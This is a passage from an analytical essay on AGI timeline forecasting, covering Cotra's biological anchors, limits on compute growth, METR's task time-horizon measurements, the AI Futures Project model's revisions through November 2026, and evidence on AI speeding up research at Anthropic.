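The three factors multiply, so modest growth in each produces very fast growth in the total. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest model of 2025 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020. Over five years, their efficiency would have grown by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Training an equally good model with 2020 algorithms would then have taken 5 × 10²⁶ × 243, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

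Suppose also that hardware and spending together grow fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. The number of years until it reaches a requirement *R* is

*t* = log(*R* ÷ 1.2 × 10²⁹) ÷ log 15.

A requirement of 10³¹ would be reached in about 1.6 years, and one of 10³⁶ in about 5.9 years. The second requirement is 100,000 times the first, but it would be reached only a little over four years later.

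| Requirement, in 2020 terms | Years after 2025 at 15x a year | At 3.6x a year | At 15x for four years, then 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 4.6 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| 10³⁶ | 5.9 | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 10.1 | 21.4 | 28.0 |

If growth is 15x a year, misjudging the requirement by a factor of ten moves the date by ten months. At 3.6x it moves the date by almost two years, and at 2x by more than three. So while growth is this fast, a rough estimate of what AGI requires is enough, and misjudging the growth rate causes a much larger error in the forecast than misjudging the brain's computing power. If growth slows before AI reaches the requirement, the estimate for the brain starts to matter again.

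The lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a weight of only 5 percent, has more or less failed already. On these figures, developers passed its threshold of 10²⁸ around 2024, and nothing like a new Industrial Revolution followed.

### Why 2050 now looks too late

Cotra did underestimate how fast effective compute would grow. Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), published in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, using a comparison that John Crox made in 2025. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, with computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Cotra and Davidson were roughly right about spending and chip prices, so they more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. But they expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by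 about 30 percent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent.

Cotra had relied mostly on a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, halved every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold progress a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. This adjustment was sensible but turned out to be in the wrong direction. Algorithmic progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and can be ten times faster at the frontier. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

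Davidson's version originally gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than Cotra's model, although it used the same estimates of what AGI requires. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030.

Cotra had revised her own forecast long before this, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She gave a median of about 2040, with 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Most of the change came from lowering the bar to automating most of AI research, which she now thought would be enough because the resulting systems could help build the rest. These systems would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so shorter horizons looked more plausible. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She acknowledged social pressures on her numbers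 too. A big revision would make her earlier self look unreasonable, which was a reason to move slowly, but most of her friends had short timelines, and almost nobody she talked to told her that hers were too short.

By 2026 she was forecasting from what AI systems could do. In January, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a 5 percent chance of AI that beats the leading expert in every field. By March, she wrote in the newsletter's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), her January forecasts about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

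People disagree about how much credit the original model deserves. Alexander thinks the method was good but one bad parameter spoiled it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects that the computation required for AGI was always the hard part to estimate, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can settle this yet, because the true requirement will stay unknown until somebody builds AGI. Combining her anchors with the measured growth rates gives a date of 2030, which many people now find plausible, but this doesn't show that the anchors were right.

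A less flattering explanation of the error is that Cotra may have chosen parameters that gave a date she was comfortable with. Daniel Kokotajlo remembers going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing each parameter to what he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030 instead of her 2050. He may have done the same, though he says that playing with the model changed his intuitions. Intuitions and models probably influence each other. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the more practical criticism that Cotra had entered the crucial growth rates as single values. If she had used ranges, the model would have put more probability on early dates.

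### Does the brain tell us anything about AI?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use power in such different ways. He thought the same was true of computation. How much AGI needs depends on what its designers know, so we can't infer how much a competent designer would need from how much evolution used to produce people.

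He also expected the designers' knowledge to change abruptly. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but many people could in 1920, and a smooth curve of improving efficiency would have predicted that change poorly. He therefore thought Cotra's estimate was too late. If scaling up current methods would only pay off in the 2050s, he argued, researchers would have thirty years to find something better, so AGI would come sooner.

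An episode in 2022 supports Yudkowsky on the first point. DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. With a better balance, the same amount of computing power produced a more capable model, which should bring AGI closer. But Cotra counted the result as a reason to expect AGI later. She had set the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data than she had thought. One reader of her update objected that a more efficient way to train models couldn't be evidence against AGI arriving soon. The reader was right unless AGI has to be as large as a brain, which Yudkowsky denied.

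The best reply to critics of Cotra's anchors is that they can be useful without being accurate. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to get AGI, so Epoch AI calls the date when it becomes affordable a "soft upper bound". A cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point on his blog Cold Takes. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, the available computation would rise this century from too little to run a brain-sized model at all to more than AGI would need even on quite conservative estimates. If the amount AGI needs is anywhere in that enormous range, we should expect it this century.

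That argument depends on the brute-force method working. In *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin (linkpost)*, Lin doubts that the architectures of 2022 would scale to AGI. She also questions whether even the evolution anchor is a safe upper limit. Matching the number of operations evolution used would not be enough to repeat its search, because somebody would also have to specify a set of possible designs that includes an AGI and that a computer can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that.

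Cotra's approach has held up better than Yudkowsky expected, although the estimated dates have moved towards his view. Alexander points out that AI has kept improving as developers added computation and refined their algorithms, without a change of method as drastic as the invention of the aeroplane. The biggest break he finds came in 2024, when developers started giving models more computation to reason with before they answer. Yet the biology seems to have contributed little to the estimate. According to Alexander, removing every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, since the high and low anchors cancel out. Cotra used the brain to set the midpoint of a range thirteen orders of magnitude wide, and the rest of the estimate depended mostly on the growth rates.

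### How long the growth can last

The estimate therefore depends on whether computing power keeps growing. Forecasters' views on this are fairly close. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), thought the growth would probably start slowing in about four years. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) predicts a worldwide computing bottleneck around 2028.

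In the most detailed public estimate of the physical limits, Epoch AI's researchers concluded in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The tightest constraint was electricity, because a run of that size needs several gigawatts, followed by the supply of advanced chips. Such a run would use 400 times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of the worked example. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would reach that size in 4.7 years, or around the end of the decade. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year until then, the run would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is beyond the short-horizon and genome anchors but a little short of the medium-horizon one, to which Cotra gave the most weight. So on her anchors, the physical limits would start to constrain training runs just as AGI was becoming about as likely as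 not.

Funding would also reach its limit at about the same time. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year and its price falls by a quarter each year, the cost of the largest training run rises about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from an assumed $1 billion in 2025, it would reach $300 billion, about 1 percent of American GDP, before the end of 2031. Cotra set this as the ceiling for a single project, based on efforts such as the Manhattan Project. Wiblin puts the large technology companies' total AI investment for 2026 at about $600 billion, which is already above the ceiling, but that pays for many models and for serving customers as well as for one training run. Companies could go beyond the ceiling if AI revenue kept up with spending. Without that revenue, investors would presumably stop them well before they reached it.

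Data is harder to assess. Readers of Cotra's 2022 update worried that there wasn't enough of it. Her typical model needed 22 trillion training examples, and one estimate put the public internet at about 3.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from. That estimate was too low, since Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Developers can also use video, buy private text or have models generate practice problems. But these are different kinds of data, and a growth curve measured on internet text may not apply to them.

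Alexander raises the possibility that better algorithms can't make up for a slowdown in the supply of chips, because algorithmic progress may itself depend on growing computation. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and many ideas only show a benefit at large scale. If progress does depend on growing computation, both will slow together, as in the last column of the table above. A requirement of 10³⁶ would then take 11.3 years to reach, compared with 5.9 at full speed.

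This changes the shape of a forecast as well as its median. Cotra's 2022 numbers put almost 4 percent on each year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1 percent on each year of the following decade. Some readers thought the drop too steep, but Cotra defended the general pattern. She argued that while spending is booming, each year adds a lot of computation and so a real chance of crossing the threshold. The boom can't continue indefinitely without transformative AI to pay for it, and if it ends first, later years add much less. On this argument, a forecast should give the next few years an unusually high probability and also keep a long tail, which is the right-skewed distribution that many forecasters report.

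### Computing power as a scale

Cotra compared AI with brains because in 2020 there was little else to compare it with. GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, was nowhere near doing a researcher's job. Today's systems do a good deal of work, and forecasters can measure how much they do.

The AI Futures Project's more recent model still uses effective compute as its scale, but it does not derive the requirement for an Automated Coder from biology. The forecasters originally set this requirement using the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called the trend in that length the best single piece of evidence about coding automation. But nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026),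 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast to 2027 that November because of METR's estimate of how much faster AI progress had become at Anthropic.

Forecasters who extend the trend in AI's abilities over time assume that chips, spending and algorithms will keep growing as they have, and the limits above are good reasons to doubt it. Suppose the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months while effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If ability depends only on effective compute and growth drops to twofold a year, each doubling in task length takes log 15 ÷ log 2, or 3.9, times as long, which is about sixteen months. Extending the earlier trend would miss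 this slowdown. The same calculation gives a first guess at how long a legal cap on computation would delay AGI.

Sarma and colleagues similarly find predictive value in computing trends, which follow from the economics of hardware and from investments companies have already made. They are more wary of the models built on those trends, which as of early 2026 put AGI in the 2030s, and want independent researchers to challenge the assumptions as they would those of a climate model. Outsiders did some of this informally for Cotra's forecast. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained early on that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, but nobody had the data to show how much that mattered until several years later.

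## What do trends in AI task performance imply about the date?

Forecasters can extend a trend in what AI systems can do without knowing how much computation AGI requires. They most often use METR's trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length grew from about 30 seconds to at least 16 hours in under four years. If it keeps growing at recent rates, AI will be able to complete month-long tasks sometime in 2027. But METR's tasks are tidier than most work, and nobody knows what task length would indicate AGI.

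### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people with relevant expertise as they do a set of tasks. It takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task, and estimates the length if nobody succeeded. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the method with three sets of tasks: 66 software steps that take seconds each, longer problems called HCAST, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

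AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results. The curve falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and one way to write it is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ).

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *b* describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is one half.

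In December 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that *b* is about 0.58, and the same curve would put the 99 percent horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

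The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks a 50 percent success rate is much too low a bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that even models that seem to have outgrown METR's tasks have plenty of room to improve at 80 or 95 percent. METR answers that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects a similar trend at higher reliability. That is a good answer about the speed of progress, but requiring higher reliability still means a later date. If horizons double every four months, Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon is about 14 months behind its 50 percent one.

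The 80 percent figure is also less trustworthy. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that improvement on very long tasks can lower an AI's 80 percent horizon, because it flattens the curve.

The last step is to plot each model's 50 percent horizon against its release date and fit a trend. The first five figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last comes from METR's March 2026 tests of an early version of the model.

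| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Ziegler and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models hadn't changed. Most later estimates of the recent doubling time are around four months.

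It isn't clear which of these rates to extend. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, argues that the fast growth since 2024 is temporary. Companies had just begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures at tasks. They could increase that spending quickly while it was a small share of the total, but not once it became a large share. The analysis predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo found the same argument plausible in December 2025, but by April he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because new models kept to the fast trend.

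### Why the measurement fails above 16 hours

To measure an AI's horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That estimate was twice the previous leader's from two months earlier, and Lee points out that nobody could tell whether the jump was real. The problem was worse for Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement over the model's 16-hour result, which was at the upper edge of what METR's tasks could measure. METR considers higher readings from those tasks unreliable.

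The sample was thin well before then. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which AI companies train their models on anyway. (The Decoder wrongly took 14 to be the size of the whole test.)

Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they require paying skilled people to do them, and each doubling of the horizon roughly doubles the cost. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would more or less give up by 2027. But METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented them as evidence that progress is fast and is becoming harder to measure.

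The new tasks include more open-ended ones and much longer ones, for which METR had to estimate how long people would take. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgement is a large part of research taste, so these results are more relevant to AGI than another doubling on programming tasks would be.

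Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, because they would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, and METR would have underestimated how long the hard tasks take.

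*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, it finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so the rapid growth in their time horizons in 2023 and 2024 probably overstates their improvement somewhat. This effect can't explain the growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumes.

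### From 16 hours to a working month

A working year is 2,000 hours, so a working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4, doublings, and going from 16 hours to a working year takes 7.0. If we count from March 2026, the different doubling times give these dates.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
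| 89 days | 10 months: January 2027 | 20 months: November 2027 |
| Four months | 14 months: May 2027 | 28 months: July 2028 |
| Seven months | 24 months: March 2028 | 49 months: April 2030 |

If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates that assume a four-month doubling time move by about five months. Choosing a different doubling time can move them by years.

None of these is a date for AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point in 2025, when many people had taken METR's first results to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether even automating coding would require an 80 percent horizon of one month or of 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, a difference of just over ten doublings. Those would take 3.4 years if the horizon doubled every four months, and six years if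 it doubled every seven.

Dating AGI from these trends is difficult partly because an AI has a different horizon for each kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's task set, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. An AI with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about two working months on the easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on the company tasks.

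METR's tasks differ from real work in ways that mostly help the AI. By METR's own account, a program can score them all, they don't involve working with anyone else, and few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites these differences, along with METR's small and unrepresentative sample of human testers, to argue that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since AI that couldn't finish an hour of tidy programming in 2024 and can finish a day of it in 2026 has certainly gained some ability. But METR itself found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

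OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on real work. It reports how often the company's agents completed internal research tasks on their own. For tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's figures that METR's graph and the forecasts that use it are badly misleading. He says the gap between them and real work is getting wider.

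METR's formula allows a rough comparison if we assume that every task falls at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale. Fitting a curve to OpenAI's two figures then gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. But the level is far lower, since OpenAI's agents were still short of the three hours that GPT-5 had reached on METR's tasks 14 months earlier. On the same curves, the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, especially to estimate horizons so far below the two-hour tasks, but the result fits Naam's complaint that reliable performance is growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. The real-world figures are therefore mainly evidence against treating METR's horizon as the length of job one can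 hand to an AI, and weaker evidence against the speed of the trend.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model, which it released in December 2025, doesn't simply extend METR's line but tries to calculate how the pace of progress will change. In simplified form, it repeats these steps through simulated time:

1. It projects the computing power and human staff of the leading AI company.
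2. It estimates how much of the company's coding AI can do, and adds human and AI work together to get the total coding labour.
3. It combines that labour with the computing power available for experiments and with research taste. The result is progress in algorithms.
4. It combines better algorithms with more training computation to get effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI is.
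5. It returns to the second step with the more capable AI.

This feedback is limited because programmers who work ten times as fast can't run ten times as many experiments on the same chips, and because each improvement in algorithms takes more research than the last. Since August 2026 the model has also included the time it takes to train a new AI, because a better algorithm doesn't improve AI abilities until someone trains an AI with it. After the Automated Coder arrives, research taste becomes the main driver of progress, both before the Superhuman AI Researcher and in the much less certain period after it.

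The forecasters still have to judge how capable an Automated Coder must be, and they first used METR's horizon to measure this. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median requirement from an 80 percent horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone would bring the milestone forward by about six months.

In August they added "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and gave it the most weight. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extend the growth of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and 20 for an Automated Coder. The calculation is

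log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. It depends heavily on present uplift, about which the evidence conflicts. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought the figure too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the date by a year, to May 2029.

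The growth rate is just as uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. But the first figure was the median among 30 heavy users, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is partly a concession to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The third anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess a company's revenue at the time it first builds an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

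All three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people guessed the parameters for all three and used the same projections of computing power. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted they might have been biased without noticing, and Eli Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift calculation. The forecasts use data on past benchmark scores and computing power, but the requirement for an Automated Coder, the rate at which taste improves and today's uplift are largely judgements.

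### Does the curve bend upwards?

The most disputed judgement is the shape of the horizon trend. On an exponential trend, every doubling takes equally long. On a superexponential one, each takes less time than the one before. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less. All the doublings together then take

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months,

and the horizon becomes infinite. This happens after 40 months whether the horizon starts at 16 hours or at one second.

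The pseudonymous physicist titotal made this one of his main objections to the model behind *AI 2027* in a long 2025 critique. A forecast of when AI can do all coding ought to depend on how good AI is at coding now, but with this kind of curve the forecast hardly does. The curve had also started to look wrong. In a reply in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one reader noted that the superexponential line in the *AI 2027* forecast put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes that August, and Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes in December.

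The defence of a faster-than-exponential curve is that the trend has to bend upward eventually. An AI's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. If AI becomes better than people at tasks of every length, there is no such length, so its horizon is infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. I think this is right about where the curve ends up, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts. That could happen after the horizon has passed a century, too late to matter to the forecast.

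The AI Futures Project let users choose an exponential curve instead. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, that choice moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if horizons kept doubling every four months. By August, the forecasters listed disagreement over the curve as a huge weakness of the horizon method. They came to prefer uplift partly because it depends less on the curve.

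### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

The project became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In *AI 2027*, the year 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, not their median forecast, though people often say it was their median and that they have since pushed it back. The mistake is understandable, because Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began in the summer of 2024, but it had slipped by a year before publication. The other authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, in which things happen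 sooner than in about four fifths of the futures the authors considered plausible.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland); intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
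| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is more capable still, so the dates understate the move in November. Also, until August the forecasters hadn't settled whether they were allowing for government intervention, and some explicitly weren't. Since then, every forecast has assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

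The December delay came mainly from changes to the model. With Lifland's median settings, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved back five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had left out the fact that software research gets harder as it advances, and a bug had exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower growth in computing power and staff, limited computing power for experiments, and revised parameters added about a year each.

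The April and August changes relied more on evidence, such as faster growth in horizons and, in August, the new anchors. The forecasts were still very wide. In August Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. Brendan Halstead, a third author, had a median of January 2029. The authors also estimated that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

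Then METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent. The estimate also contradicted the correction that had added the most time to the forecast in December, which was that AI would help little before it could do all the coding.

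Largely because of this surprise, all the authors moved their date for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors checked the 2027 date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
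| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

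Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the few simulations in which progress had already sped up as much as METR's report implied, so it depends on treating a rough estimate as fact. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The predicted date moved later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

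How much to believe the November forecast therefore depends on how much one trusted the model beforehand. Suppose that its 4 percent was a reasonable prior, and that METR would report a speed-up this large 80 percent of the time if it were real and 15 percent of the time if it weren't. The chance that the speed-up is real is then

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 18 percent.

With a prior of 30 percent, it would be 70 percent. The percentages for METR's accuracy are invented, but the calculation shows why two people can read the same report and reach very different conclusions. The authors mostly decided that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable given how many of its parameters were guesses, but it also means the model can't be a very good guide to what happens next.

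## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic is probably improving its AI about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, and most of the increase probably comes from using AI in its own research. METR reached that judgement on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of examining the company's internal data. Nobody has published better evidence, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Some sceptics think the speed-up is nearer 1.4 times, or that AI explains only about half of it.

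The shortest AGI forecasts depend heavily on this measurement, especially the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues. They calculate that the amount by which AI is speeding up progress is already five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Faster workers and faster progress

When people say AI makes research three times as fast, they may mean that one person works faster, that a whole company does research faster, or that the company's AI systems improve faster. AI usually speeds up one person's work much more than it speeds up the improvement of the company's AI systems.

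In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that wouldn't have been worth doing without it. Experiments are a better check than people's own estimates, but they have become less reliable now that people who find AI useful are reluctant to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes evidence that newer tools speed developers up, whereas tools from early 2025 slowed them down.

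Ryan Greenblatt measures how much AI speeds up a whole company by its "serial labour acceleration". In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he defines a fourfold acceleration as AI assistance being as valuable to the company as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. This differs from the average speedup employees report for themselves, because faster coding doesn't make experiments finish sooner.

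The effect on AI capabilities is smaller again. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms (the others include computing power for experiments), and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. Suppose that engineering takes three quarters of researchers' time, that algorithmic progress grows as the 0.6 power of labour, and that algorithms account for 70 percent of overall progress. The first two of these numbers are invented. Then

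labour: 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 1.6) = 1.39

algorithms: 1.39^0.6 = 1.22

overall: 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.22 = 1.15.

So a company could honestly report a large gain in its engineers' productivity while its models improved only slightly faster than before.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to thezvi, who quotes its report at length, the data Anthropic shared included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's past algorithmic efficiency, computing power used for training, headcount, spending on AI agents, the amount of code written, and internal surveys on how much AI helped each team. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration met METR frequently and helped collect and analyse the data. Lorica (2026),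 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models.

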